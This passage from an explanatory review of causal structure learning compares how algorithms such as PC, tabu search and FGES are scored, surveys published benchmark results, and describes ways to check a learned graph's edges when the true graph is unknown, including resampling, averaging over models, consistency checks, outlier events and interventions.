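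Other runs on the same table could have isolated some of the causes. Running uGLAD on the converted data would have shown how much the categories mattered, and replacing AIC with BIC, how many edges depended on the lenient penalty. Column order is another possible cause, since tabu search can return different edges when the columns are reordered. Removing BMI and weight gain would have tested the effect of the formulas. The published results include none of these runs, so they cannot show what share of the disputed edges came from each cause.

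## How much do methods disagree on other data, and does any one win?

The papers on the birth records describe the differences between their graphs in words, without a standard measure. Other studies have compared more methods on more datasets and measured the disagreement. The method that looks best in those studies depends heavily on how the researchers counted.

### How to score the difference between two graphs

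Counting differences only makes sense between graphs of the same type, so a Bayesian network needs moralising before it can be compared with a CI graph. The count for two Bayesian networks also depends on whether they are compared as directed graphs or as equivalence classes. For example, A → C → B and A ← C ← B differ by two edge reversals as directed graphs but belong to the same equivalence class.

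Once the true and learned graphs are of the same type, the usual measures all come from four counts. TP is the number of true edges found, FN the number of true edges missed, FP the number of false edges added, and TN the number of pairs correctly left unjoined. Precision is TP/(TP + FP), recall is TP/(TP + FN), and F1 combines the two. Structural Hamming distance (SHD) is FP + FN, with a reversed arrow counted as one error or, in some versions, half an error.

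Constantinou (2019), in *Evaluating structure learning algorithms with a balanced scoring function*, argues that SHD favours graphs with too few edges, and proposes an alternative, the balanced scoring function (BSF). With a for the number of true edges and i for the number of pairs that the true graph leaves unjoined, it is:

BSF = ½ (TP/a + TN/i − FP/i − FN/a)

Since TP + FN = a and TN + FP = i, this simplifies to TP/a − FP/i, the share of true edges the method finds minus the share of pairs without a true edge that it wrongly joins. A perfect graph scores 1, and an empty graph scores 0.

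One of Constantinou's examples shows how the measures can conflict. The true graph has ten variables and ten edges, which leaves 35 pairs unconnected. One learned graph is empty. The other has 30 edges, including all ten true ones, but two of those ten point the wrong way and get half credit.

| Learned graph | True edges found | False edges | SHD (lower is better) | BSF (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
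| Empty | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 edges | 9 | 20 | 21 | 0.33 |

The empty graph scores better on SHD and the dense one scores better on BSF because the two measures penalize false edges differently. Adding an edge improves SHD only if the edge is more likely than not to be true. It improves BSF if the edge is more likely to be true than an edge between a randomly chosen pair of nodes, which here has a 10 in 45 (22%) chance.

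BSF is also biased in large, sparse graphs. In a network with 109 variables and 195 edges, about 3% of pairs have an edge, so a program could raise its BSF by adding edges even if only one in 25 of them were true. A biologist who must test every edge in the laboratory would do better to judge methods by precision, while someone drawing up a long list of candidates might prefer BSF. In Constantinou's review of 137 papers on structure learning, 69 used only one kind of evaluation.

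### Ten graphs of one health survey

Kitson and Constantinou (2019), in *Learning Bayesian networks from demographic and health survey data*, ran eight algorithms on a survey of 259,627 young children in India. They chose 28 variables that might be related to childhood diarrhoea, such as family wealth, the mother's education, breastfeeding and the source of drinking water, and made them all categorical. They ran one of the algorithms, FGES (a fast version of greedy equivalence search), with three limits on the number of edges per variable, so they had ten graphs in all.

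The graphs had between 31 and 111 edges. Some were split into fragments with no edges between them, and one had 11 fragments. A fragmented graph implies that variables in different fragments are independent, which is hard to believe of wealth, education and health.

Tabu search produced the densest graph. Grow-Shrink, which uses independence tests to find each variable's Markov blanket, produced one of the two sparsest. The two graphs shared 24 connected pairs, about a fifth of all the pairs that either one connected, and the arrow pointed the same way in only 12 of them. Another 87 edges appeared only in the tabu graph and 7 only in the Grow-Shrink graph.

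A single setting could matter as much as the choice of algorithm. FGES returned 41 edges when each variable could have at most three edges, 55 with a limit of four, and 106 with no limit. Methods that used the same score could also disagree. Tabu search and unlimited FGES both searched for a graph with a high BIC, but their graphs were 71 changes apart.

Kitson, who was not an expert on diarrhoea, drew a reference graph with 68 edges from published research to score the graphs against. The table includes a random graph and an empty one for comparison.

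| Method | Edges | Fragments | SHD | F1 | BSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabu search | 111 | 1 | 113 | 0.380 | 0.379 |
| FGES, no limit | 106 | 1 | 124 | 0.333 | 0.294 |
| PC | 54 | 4 | 89 | 0.246 | 0.211 |
| FGES, at most three edges per variable | 41 | 1 | 85 | 0.202 | 0.160 |
| Grow-Shrink | 31 | 11 | 71 | 0.202 | 0.175 |
| Random graph | 61 | 1 | 114 | 0.078 | 0.022 |
| Empty graph | 0 | 28 | 68 | 0 | 0 |

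By SHD, the empty graph beats every algorithm, and the random graph beats unlimited FGES. By F1 and BSF, tabu search is best and both artificial graphs come last.

Larger samples did not make the methods agree more. When Kitson and Constantinou drew random samples of different sizes, tabu search and FGES kept adding edges as the sample grew. Three other algorithms, IAMB, MMHC and RSMAX2, lost edges once the sample passed roughly 25,000 to 50,000 rows, and their BIC scores fell too. The researchers could not explain this. Filling in missing values also gave noticeably different graphs from deleting incomplete rows, even at the same sample size. For three of the ten set-ups, the BSF between the two graphs was below 0.5.

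Adding outside knowledge did help. Kitson and Constantinou first sorted the variables into tiers and banned arrows from later tiers to earlier ones, so no graph could show diarrhoea causing a child's size at birth. Then they added four summary variables, such as overall hygiene, each calculated from several existing ones, and required certain arrows into diarrhoea. The table shows how closely the graphs matched, averaged over all pairs of methods.

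| Measure | No knowledge | Tiers only | All knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.281 | 0.410 | 0.497 |
| SHD | 69.1 | 69.2 | 76.4 |
| BSF | 0.331 | 0.374 | 0.448 |

The methods' graphs became more similar by F1 and BSF but less similar by SHD, probably because the summary variables added edges. The tiers mostly reversed arrows without changing their number. Some of the later convergence was automatic, since every program had to include the same required arrows. Even with all these additions, the average F1 between two methods was only about 0.5.

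### Separating the criterion from the algorithm

Comparisons like this one, between tabu search with BIC and PC with a 5% test, change both how graphs are explored and how much evidence is required for an edge.

Scutari, Graafland and Gutiérrez (2018), in *Who Learns Better Bayesian Network Structures*, removed the second difference. They built an independence test that finds a dependence exactly when adding the arrow would raise BIC, and used it in test-based methods such as PC. They used both the test and BIC in hybrid methods, which run tests before a score-based search. They then repeated the experiment with a second matched test and score, based on the probability of the graph given the data.

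They simulated data from ten categorical and four Gaussian networks, with 20 samples at each of six sizes. They counted a sample as small if it had fewer rows than the network had parameters. The table shows how often tabu search had the lowest SHD of all the methods.

| Data | BIC | Probability of the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical, small samples | 4 of 10 networks | 9 of 10 networks |
| Categorical, large samples | 10 of 10 networks | 8 of 10 networks |
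| Gaussian, small and large samples | 0 of 8 cases | 7 of 8 cases |

On Gaussian data with BIC as the criterion, two score-based methods, tabu search and simulated annealing, did worse than every test-based and hybrid method in all eight cases. With a different criterion, tabu search moved from near the bottom to the top in seven of the eight.

BIC's main problem was that it admitted too many arrows. In small Gaussian samples, tabu search and simulated annealing returned between two and ten times the true number, while the test-based and hybrid methods returned between a tenth and four fifths of it. BIC's penalty is very light when there are few rows. The smallest samples for one 46-variable network had only 16 rows, so an arrow had to raise the log-likelihood by just 1.4. About one unrelated pair in eight passes that threshold, or roughly 130 of the 1,035 pairs, and the network has only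 70 true arrows. The second criterion included a prior probability of 1 in 45 for each possible parent in this network. This raises the log-likelihood gain required for each arrow by another 3.8, which probably accounts for much of the improvement.

The same lenient threshold did less harm to PC because a false edge has to pass many tests to stay in the graph, though PC can still lose true edges. Tabu search can add an arrow whenever it looks worthwhile given one set of parents, so a lenient threshold leads it to add false arrows.

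Scutari and colleagues confirmed few of the supposed differences between classes of method. On categorical data, tabu search was the most accurate in large samples and often faster than the test-based methods, which have a reputation for speed. Hybrid methods were neither faster nor more accurate than test-based ones overall. An influential 2006 comparison had found the hybrid method MMHC faster and more accurate than tabu search, a result that Scutari and colleagues attributed partly to mismatched criteria and to settings that are no longer considered good practice.

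They also tried the methods on 360 months of real temperature records from 648 points around the world. Nobody knows the true graph, so they checked how well each network fitted the data and whether it reproduced the known tendency of the Indian Ocean to be warm when El Niño warms the tropical Pacific. With a heavy penalty, PC and Grow-Shrink fitted best, but their graphs had at most 501 arrows and no long-distance links. With a lighter penalty, their arrow directions conflicted and did not form a valid network. Tabu search produced a network with 2,127 arrows that reproduced the El Niño pattern. The denser graph was more useful for this purpose, but the test does not show how many of its arrows were right.

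### What errors in the data do to the rankings

Simulated tables are cleaner than real ones. To see how much this matters, Constantinou, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Large-scale empirical validation of Bayesian Network structure learning algorithms with noisy data*, corrupted simulated data. They generated up to a million rows from each of six categorical networks with 8 to 109 variables. Then they made some values missing and others wrong, merged categories or removed whole variables, at rates of about 5% or 10%. They ran 15 algorithms on the clean and corrupted tables, which produced about 10,000 graphs and took seven months of computing time.

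The table gives overall ranks out of 15 for some of the algorithms.

| Method | Clean data, F1 | Noisy data, F1 | Noisy data, SHD | Noisy data, BSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Tabu search | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Exact search (GOBNILP) | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| MMHC | 10 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| PC | 11 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| NOTEARS | 15 | 14 | 15 | 15 |

The simplest search came first on noisy data by two of the three measures, though its lead over tabu search was negligible, with an average F1 rank of 3.60 against 3.62. Tabu search and exact search look more thoroughly for a high-scoring graph, but this did not make their graphs more accurate. Constantinou and colleagues conclude that a better fit does not imply a more accurate graph. MMHC came first by the third measure, SHD, largely because it returns few edges, and it ranked only ninth by BSF.

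All four kinds of noise together reduced accuracy by 30% to 37%. Missing and wrong values did the most damage. Merged categories and removed variables did less, perhaps because they affected at most about a tenth of the variables. Methods designed to allow for unmeasured variables had no advantage when variables were removed.

These rankings have the weakness Scutari and colleagues identified. Each program ran with its default settings, so hill-climbing and tabu search used BIC, exact search used BDeu with at most three parents per variable, and PC used a 1% test. Constantinou and colleagues also scored each learned graph against the exact arrows of the true graph, because decisions about interventions depend on direction. Where the data cannot determine a direction, hill-climbing may choose it by column order, so part of its score depends on chance.

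### Ten times the data, three fewer errors

More rows should reduce the errors that come from chance, but the gain can be small. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) report an example as a side result in *CasualSynth*, a paper about generating artificial data. They ran PC on simulated data from ALARM, a model for monitoring intensive-care patients with 37 variables and 46 arrows. PC's graph had an SHD of 12 with 1,000 rows and 9 with 10,000. On the same 10,000 rows, greedy equivalence search made 5 errors and NOTEARS made 4. On Asia, the eight-variable model of chest disease, PC went from one error to two as the rows increased.

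This evidence is thin, because Cheng and colleagues don't report how much their results varied between runs, and their breakdown of the 12 errors by variable adds up to 11. But their explanation for the remaining errors is plausible. Many were in the part of ALARM that models the ventilator, where one variable almost determines the next. As with the formulas in the birth records, this can cause a test to remove a true edge.

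The noisy-data study also included ALARM, and its results there are less encouraging. Constantinou and colleagues report each method's score as a position between the worst and best at each sample size. Converted back to raw scores, these positions give the following averages for PC, over clean and noisy data together, with reversed arrows counted as half an error.

| Rows | SHD | F1 | BSF |
|---|---|---|---|
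| 1,000 | 25 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 28 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 39 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

With a hundred times as many rows, PC found more true edges, which raised its BSF, but it added so many false ones that its SHD rose by more than half. Noise is probably the reason, because if some values of a middle variable are wrong, conditioning on it removes only part of its influence, as with a banded measurement. More rows make the leftover dependence easier to detect. Even the best SHD any algorithm achieved on ALARM barely changed, from 19.8 at 1,000 rows to 21.4 at a million.

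### A financial panel where simple correlation did best

The studies with known true graphs all used simulated data. In *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026) used real records of 2,901 US public companies over 31 quarters to study which of 71 types of corporate action, such as a change of senior staff, directly affect which of 11 items in the accounts, such as revenue or equity. They know of no earlier benchmark with naturally occurring, rare and dated interventions. In CausalBench, a 2025 benchmark built on single-cell experiments, scientists designed the interventions.

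Three annotators judged each pair of action and item without seeing the data. They labelled 222 pairs direct, 429 not direct and 130 uncertain, and the researchers excluded the uncertain pairs. These labels are opinions about accounting, not experimental results, and the annotators were unanimous on only 95 of the 222 direct pairs.

Jonnalagedda and colleagues scored each method by the chance that it ranks a direct pair above one that is not, where guessing gives 0.5. The first ranking compares the items that one action might affect. Some items are labelled direct far more often than others, so a rule that ignores the financial data and uses only the labels for other actions scores 0.860. The second ranking removes this advantage by converting each score into a percentile among pairs with the same item.

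| Method | Within each action | Item's advantage removed |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-correlation between action and later item | 0.824 | 0.643 |
| Longitudinal LiNGAM, which relies on non-Gaussian noise | 0.700 | 0.506 |
| PCMCI+, a relative of PC for time series | 0.650 | 0.548 |
| Average change after an action | 0.646 | 0.571 |
| VAR Granger, which tests whether past actions improve prediction | 0.620 | 0.579 |
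| NTS-NOTEARS, a neural relative of NOTEARS | 0.575 | 0.380 |
| MiTCD, a neural method for mixed data | 0.541 | 0.482 |
| DYNOTEARS, NOTEARS for time series | 0.528 | 0.501 |

Simple pairwise correlation clearly won the first ranking. It also led the second, but its 90% interval (0.585 to 0.698) overlaps that of VAR Granger (0.528 to 0.630). The researchers used the labels to choose each method's best configuration, so all the scores are too optimistic. PCMCI+ was too slow to tune fully and may have done better with more computing time.

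Unlike most comparisons, this one measured how far the data strayed from what the methods need:

- **Extreme values.** Even after the researchers trimmed the extremes, 1% of the rows carried between 27% and 76% of each item's total squared size. A method that minimises squared error is mostly fitting those rows.
- **Persistence.** Five of the 11 items were hard to tell from random walks, so successive quarters added little independent evidence.
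- **Overlap between items.** The other ten items explained 83% of the variance of the most predictable one, which leaves little for a conditional test to work with.
- **Rare actions.** Detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation four times in five took about 752 occurrences. Forty of the 71 actions had fewer, and they accounted for 132 of the 222 direct pairs.
- **Bundled actions.** For the typical action, another action occurred at the same company in the same quarter 89% of the time.

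Bundling helps explain why correlation could beat methods designed to improve on it. When two actions nearly always occur together, conditioning on one removes much of the visible effect of the other. Jonnalagedda and colleagues tested this by skipping the hardest part of structure learning, the search for what to condition on. For items that measure flows, such as revenue, they conditioned on the other direct causes in the annotators' graph. In theory, this should separate direct pairs from the rest, but the first score fell from 0.647 to 0.533 on the unscaled data. Depending on how the data were prepared, 64% to 83% of the detectable associations labelled "not direct" remained. Either the annotators' graph lacks important causes, or the table does, or the tests cannot handle such data, and a better search for conditioning sets would solve none of these problems.

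### What predicts which method does well

The class of method is a poor guide to which method will do best once the criterion is fixed, and so is the size of the network. Scutari and colleagues found no systematic change in the rankings between networks with fewer than 50 variables and larger ones. The evidence on the amount of data per parameter is mixed. With BIC on categorical data, tabu search won in either four or all ten networks, depending on that amount. But when Constantinou and colleagues arranged their results by rows per parameter, the ranks varied without a clear pattern, and even tabu search did badly in some cases.

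How well a method's assumptions fit the data is a better predictor of its performance. NOTEARS, which was designed for continuous data, ranked near the bottom in the noisy-data study, but the researchers ran it on only one network, whose variables were ordered categories. In the benchmark of differentiable methods, it made far fewer errors than PC on continuous data whose scales helped it.

For categorical tables with many rows and no extremely rare values, hill-climbing and tabu search have the best record by F1 and BSF. For Gaussian data with few rows, the same searches need a stronger penalty than BIC. None of the comparisons of Bayesian network methods included a table that mixes categories with measurements, so these studies don't support a single choice for such tables. The financial panel did mix the two, and the properties of its data limited every method. Most of those properties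 can be measured in advance: the weight of extreme values, the persistence of each series, the overlap between columns, and how often each rare event occurs.

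## How can an edge be checked when the true graph is unknown?

Someone who has learned a graph from real data usually doesn't know the true graph and so can't compare the two. They can still check edges, but each check finds only certain kinds of error. For example, rerunning the method on different rows shows which edges depend on chance, but not which depend on a bad coding of the data.

### Rerunning the method on resampled rows

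The bootstrap draws as many rows as the table contains, at random and with replacement, so some rows appear several times and others not at all. The program learns a graph from each of perhaps 200 such samples and counts how often each edge appears. If an edge appears in only 40% of the graphs, its presence in the original graph depended heavily on which rows happened to be in the table.

Bootstrap frequencies overstate the support for false edges. Two unrelated variables nearly always have a small correlation by chance. A bootstrap sample carries over that correlation and adds a sampling error of about the same size, which roughly doubles the variance of the correlation. The table gives the share of unrelated Gaussian pairs that each rule connects with an edge when the original dataset has 1,000 rows.

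| Rule | Original table | Bootstrap sample | Random half of the rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 16% | 32% | 16% |
| BIC | 0.9% | 6.4% | 1.3% |

Half-samples drawn without replacement avoid the problem because each is an ordinary sample with fewer rows, but the smaller size makes weak edges harder to detect.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, limit the number of false edges by running the method on many random halves of the data, usually over a range of penalties, and keeping the edges that appear in at least a share π of the runs. They tested this on a regression with 115 samples and 4,088 genes, in which they shuffled the values of all but six genes so that only those six could be relevant. A lasso with its penalty set by cross-validation picked 14 of the shuffled genes. When they ranked genes by how often the lasso selected them, the top four were all unshuffled.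 A version that also randomised the selection step ranked all six unshuffled genes ahead of every shuffled one.

The method comes with a bound. If p is the number of possible edges and q the average number selected per half-sample, then:

expected number of false edges ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

With 100 variables there are 4,950 possible edges. If the method selects 100 edges per run and the cutoff is 0.9, the bound is 10,000 / (0.8 × 4,950), or about 2.5 false edges.

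The bound assumes that the method does no worse than random guessing and that false edges are exchangeable, which means roughly that each is equally likely to be selected. A false edge then has at most a 100/4,950, or 2%, chance of entering the graph built from one half of the data. The other half contains different rows, so the chance that the edge enters both graphs is at most 0.04%. An edge with an overall frequency of 90% must appear in both halves at least 80% of the time, so the chance that a false edge reaches the cutoff is at most 0.04% / 0.8, or 0.05%. Multiplying by the 4,950 possible edges gives a bound of 2.5 on the expected number of false edges.

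This limits the expected number of false edges but not the proportion of selected edges that are false. If 80 edges pass the cutoff, an expected 2.5 false ones is a small problem, but if only five pass, half of them could be false.

Exchangeability is unlikely to hold for a graph, because a false edge is much more likely between two variables with a strong common neighbour than between two unrelated variables. *High-Dimensional Inference* (2014) calls the condition restrictive but apparently far from necessary in practice. Philipp, Lee and Xing found in *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) that complex structure made the error control less reliable.

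Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, proved bounds that need neither assumption. They pair each half-sample with a second one made up of the rows it left out. But, as *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) points out, these bounds limit only the number of selected variables that the method would rarely pick from a random half-sample. A false edge that the method picks almost every time does not count towards the limit.

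Discretisation produces this kind of false edge. In the earlier chain of X, Y and Z, recording only whether Y is above its median left X and Z with a false correlation of 0.39. In a half-sample of a 1,000-row table, that correlation is about nine standard errors from zero, so the false edge appears in practically every half-sample and every bootstrap sample, and no cutoff removes it. Resampling changes the rows, but every sample has the same crude version of Y. Errors caused by a missing column or a wrong assumption about the distribution persist across samples in the same way.

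### Random-forest graphs for mixed data

Fellinghauer, Bühlmann and colleagues (2011), in *Stable Graphical Model Estimation with Random Forests*, applied stability selection to tables that mix categories and measurements. On each of 100 half-samples of the data, they train a random forest to predict each variable from all the others, then shuffle one predictor at a time and measure how much accuracy falls. These losses are not comparable between forests that predict a category and forests that predict a measurement, so the method uses only the ranking of predictors within each forest. Each possible edge has two ranks, one from each direction, and the method uses the worse one. The q best-ranked edges form the graph for that half-sample, and the final graph contains the edges that appear in at least 75 of the 100 graphs.

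The user chooses an acceptable number of false edges, and the bound determines q. Fellinghauer and colleagues tested whether the bound held on simulated tables with 100 rows and 50, 100 or 200 variables. In most settings, the number of false edges stayed well below the bound. The bound failed for mixed data with 200 variables, and for curved relationships among 100 or more Gaussian variables. The researchers suspect that exchangeability failed in these cases. For the mixed data, they also suspect that the simulation violated their assumption that each variable depends on the others only through its average. A category that changes the spread of a measurement would violate this assumption.

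Fellinghauer and colleagues then applied the method to the 2007 Swiss Health Survey, with 18,760 respondents and 20 variables, and allowed five expected false edges. General health had an edge to limits on everyday activities but not to impairment or pain. They find this plausible, since someone with a spinal cord injury but good support may have few limits and report good health. Filling in the missing values instead of deleting incomplete rows gave the same graph.

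Five variables, including smoking and migration background, had no edges. This is weak evidence that they are unrelated to the rest. Twenty variables have 190 possible edges, but if five false edges are expected, the formula allows only 21 edges per half-sample. A real but modest dependence is left out of the graph if 21 others are stronger, however many people answer the survey. When the researchers removed three variables that described the respondent's canton, an edge appeared between migration background and contact with family and friends, probably because edges involving the canton variables had been taking up some of the limited places.

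In a second application, the researchers looked for risk factors for poor development, using 133 variables from only 34 infants with Down's syndrome who were recovering from heart surgery. The scores for motor and cognitive development were joined only to each other, even when the researchers allowed 50 expected false edges. The other edges looked sensible, such as those between a newborn's health scores at one, five and ten minutes after birth. But about a third of the infants lacked those scores, and the researchers had filled them in with another random forest, so they could not rule out that this had created the edges.

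### Averaging over graphs

A score such as BDeu can also express uncertainty about an edge without resampling. If the score gives the probability of each graph given the data, the probability of an edge is the sum over all graphs that contain it:

P(edge | data) = Σ P(G | data), over graphs G with the edge

In the breast cancer data, the arrow V3 → V8 appeared when α rose from 1 to 1.02. If the graphs with and without this arrow were the only two possible, its probability would rise only from 48% to 50.5%.

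With more than a handful of variables, a program cannot sum over every possible graph. Constantinou and colleagues mention that it can instead average over the best few equivalence classes or draw graphs at random in proportion to their probability. They also note that Madigan and others argued in 1996 for averaging over equivalence classes rather than individual directed graphs. The choice matters because classes contain different numbers of graphs. If the only edges are between A and C and between B and C, three of the four possible directed graphs belong to one class, and the collider (A → C ← B) is alone in its own. Giving every directed graph the same prior probability therefore gives the collider a third of the prior probability of the other class.

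Constantinou and colleagues' algorithm is a form of hill-climbing that moves at each step to the graph with the best average score across itself and its neighbours, so an isolated high score counts for less. They found this particularly effective on noisy data.

A bootstrap frequency is not the probability that an edge exists, and Fellinghauer and colleagues warn against reading the stability cutoff as one. But edge probabilities also depend on the columns and the model. If all three variables in the chain are split at their medians, adding the false edge raises the log-likelihood by about 95 with 10,000 rows, against a BIC penalty of 9. Averaging over graphs would give this edge a probability of practically 100%.

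Another option is to average the output of different algorithms and ask an expert about the disputed edges. Tench and Demeester (2026), in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, do this with eight algorithms, including PC, tabu search and greedy equivalence search. They include an edge if more than half of the algorithms join the two variables, and otherwise ask the expert whether a causal link is plausible. They also ask about an edge's direction unless at least 90% of the algorithms that found the edge agree on it. Once they reach the limit on questions, they follow the majority of the algorithms.

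They tested this on data simulated from seven published networks, with and without added errors. The expert was a program that knew the true graph and answered correctly 70% of the time about whether an edge existed and 90% of the time about its direction. With two questions per variable, the combined graph had a significantly better F1 than any one algorithm in most settings. On data without added errors, its F1 was significantly better than that of PC in 69% of settings and that of greedy equivalence search in 96%.

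Most of that gain came from finding more edges, not from making each edge more trustworthy:

| Questions per variable | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| No limit | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Precision falls as the simulated expert answers more questions, because the expert can approve an edge that only one algorithm found. The expert also says yes to indirect causes, as a human expert might. Someone who wants a short list of reliable edges would do better with few questions and a majority vote.

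Tench and Demeester also tried a small language model, GPT-5 nano, as the expert on five of the networks. Its accuracy averaged 93% on edge direction and 66% on edge existence, but on a network about property investment its accuracy on existence was only 44%, worse than chance. Some of these networks, such as Asia and ALARM, are decades-old textbook examples that may have been in the model's training data, so it could do worse on a new problem.

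### When several algorithms agree

A well-known justification for majority voting is Condorcet's 1785 proof that if voters decide independently, and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Tench and Demeester point out that structure-learning algorithms are not independent, because they use the same data and work on similar principles.

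When AIC, the 5% test and BIC all join a pair, their agreement is no stronger evidence of an edge than BIC's result alone, because any correlation large enough for BIC is also large enough for the other two. With 1,000 rows, all three join about 9 in 1,000 unrelated pairs. If their errors were independent, the rates given earlier imply that they would all join the same unrelated pair only about 7 times in 100,000.

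*Can Causal Discovery Algorithms Help in Generating Legal Arguments?* (Wasmatkar, Adhikary and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement of this kind. Legal experts read 150 homicide cases and recorded which of 17 concepts, such as a riot, a property dispute or a death sentence, applied to each. The researchers ran six algorithms on the resulting table and kept the relations that more than one algorithm found. Six relations remained, each found by at least three algorithms, and the researchers take this agreement as a sign of robustness.

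Three of the six relations point from riots, inconsistent evidence, and delays or failures by the prosecution to political rivalry. Only two of the 150 cases involved political rivalry, and they were also the only two with both a riot and inconsistent evidence. Wasmatkar and colleagues conclude that a homicide with these two features can be argued to be political "with certainty". But if only 22% of such homicides were political, two of them would still both be political about one time in twenty.

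Another edge runs from physical assault to property dispute. Of the 150 cases, 70 involved an assault, and those 70 included all five property disputes. If the two were unrelated, this would happen about 2% of the time. The 17 concepts form 136 pairs, so we would expect about three coincidences this unlikely even if none of the concepts were related.

The algorithms agreed because they all saw the same few cases. Some also work in similar ways. GRaSP and BOSS, two of the three that found all the political relations, both search through orderings of the variables for the graph with the best score. Stability selection would have exposed the reliance on so few cases. About a quarter of random half-samples contain neither of the two political cases, so in those the political rivalry column is all zeros and cannot have an edge. An edge to political rivalry could therefore appear in at most about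 75% of the half-samples, well below a 90% cutoff.

Agreement is more informative when the data suit all the methods. In *The Intersection-Validation Method for Evaluating Bayesian Network Structure Learning Without Ground Truth*, Viinikka (2019) simulated categorical data from six known networks and ran an exact search with five scores. In tables of up to 800 rows, about 2% of the edges that all five scores agreed on were false, and about 4% of the absences they agreed on were wrong. But for a 19-edge model of fungal disease in barley, the five scores had hardly any edges in common until the table had 6,400 rows.

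Viinikka proposes using the agreed part of the graph as a stand-in for the true graph when ranking algorithms. Across the simulations, this ranked two scores correctly nearly nine times in ten. Prediction on held-out rows was a poorer guide. In three of the six networks, at some sample sizes, the scores that predicted better tended to produce less accurate graphs.

These tables were complete and came from a Bayesian network, as all five scores assume. When methods share a false assumption, they can all make the same mistake. If every method receives the version of the chain with Y cut into two bands, every method that works properly will join X and Z. Comparing a method run on the banded table with one run on the original measurements would reveal far more than adding a sixth algorithm.

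### Looking for contradictions

Learning graphs from different subsets of the variables can reveal errors that resampling rows cannot. In *Self-Compatibility*, Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023) run the same algorithm on several such subsets and check whether a single larger graph could have produced all the results.

In one of their examples, the PC algorithm analyses X and Y twice, once with a third variable Z₁ and once with Z₂. With Z₁, it infers that X causes Y. With Z₂, an exact cancellation makes Y and Z₂ independent, although both depend on X. PC therefore infers that X is a collider, with arrows from Y and Z₂, so the arrow now runs from Y to X. The two results cannot both be right. Resampling would not have revealed the contradiction, because the cancellation holds in the whole population, not just in the sample.

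Faller and colleagues also count how often such contradictions arise. In simulations, algorithms that produced more contradictions tended to return graphs further from the true one, so the count can help researchers choose between algorithms.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. Faller and colleagues describe a useless algorithm that always passes. It sorts the variables by a simple criterion, draws an arrow from each variable to every later one, and adds a hidden common cause for every pair. Failing can also mislead, because an algorithm may find the right graph from the full table but produce a contradictory one from a subset of the columns. Leaving out a column can also create an unmeasured common cause, which PC assumes does not exist, so FCI, a relative of PC that allows for such causes, is a fairer choice for this test.

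A version of the same check works for CI graphs. An analyst can drop one variable and learn the graph again. If the first graph was right, new edges should appear only between neighbours of the dropped variable. A new edge anywhere else means at least one of the graphs is wrong.

*How PC-based Methods Err* (2025) looks for contradictions within a single run of PC. The algorithm builds its graph from many independence tests, and the finished graph may conflict with some of their results. Suppose a table contains birthweight and two nearly identical measures of gestational age, both correlated with birthweight. A common version of PC will find birthweight independent of each measure given the other, and delete both edges. The final graph then implies that birthweight is unrelated to gestational age, which PC's first tests had rejected.

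The paper turns such conflicts into a coherency score. In its simulations, the score was a rough substitute for the distance to the true graph. When the data violated PC's assumptions, the score levelled off at a lower value as the number of rows grew. Calculating it on growing portions of a table can therefore help show whether errors come from too few rows or from a broken assumption.

Neither check catches the false edge in the banded chain. With Y split into two bands, every pair among X, Y and Z is dependent, whether or not we condition on the third variable, so the learned graph is a triangle. That triangle is consistent with all the test results and with all the graphs on two variables.

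### What one extreme event can reveal

*Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) uses a single abnormal event, such as a fault in a computer network, to test a directed graph. A fault at one variable may produce extreme values in the variables it affects. But those variables still respond normally to their causes, so their values should not be surprising given their parents' values.

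Suppose X has variance 1 and Y = X + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. A fault pushes X to 5, and Y comes out at 5.5. Under the correct graph, X → Y, the expected value of Y is 5, and a deviation of 0.5 or more has a probability of 62%. Under the wrong graph, Y → X, a fault at X should not affect Y. A value of 5.5 is then nearly four standard deviations from the average, and a deviation at least that large has a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so the test rejects this graph.

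With more variables, the test combines these probabilities for all of them except the source of the fault. If nobody knows the source, the analyst can try every possibility and use the largest combined probability. This needs only an upper limit on the number of sources. In the example, it still gives the wrong graph a probability of 0.15%.

Orchard and colleagues tried the test on two real systems. The first was an online pet shop. Other researchers had proposed reversing the arrows in its map of which service calls which and using the result as the causal graph. The test rejected this graph more often than chance would explain, and for almost all faults when traffic was high. Eulig and others, using a different test, found the same graph better than a random one. Both findings can be true, because a graph can be far better than chance and still contain errors. The second system was a laboratory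 device with lights and sensors whose causal structure is known from its design. Orchard's test rejected that structure no more often than the test's error rate allowed.

The test can detect when a variable affected by the fault has been given no parents, parents that the fault did not reach, or its own effects as parents. It cannot check parts of the graph that the fault did not affect. It is also unlikely to detect a superfluous arrow, because adding an irrelevant parent to the correct ones does not change the expected value. The test needs continuous variables and a directed graph, so it cannot check the output of uGLAD or an NGR. If an analyst picks an event because it looks extreme and then uses it in the test, the test will reject correct graphs too often.

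### Intervening

The strongest check is to change one variable from outside and see what else changes. If an experimenter sets X at random, nothing else can influence X, so any variable that still depends on X must be affected by it. One such experiment can settle the direction of an arrow that no amount of observational data could determine. Orchard and colleagues note that researchers often regard data from such experiments as the gold standard for evaluating a graph.

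The experiment has to test the relationship that the edge represents. If randomising X changes Z, then X affects Z by some route. Testing for a direct arrow also requires holding the variables in between fixed. In the chain from X through Y to Z, fixing Y at an exact value stops Z from responding to X, which shows that the direct edge from X to Z is false. Choosing people in the same half of Y would not show this, because Y can still vary within that half.

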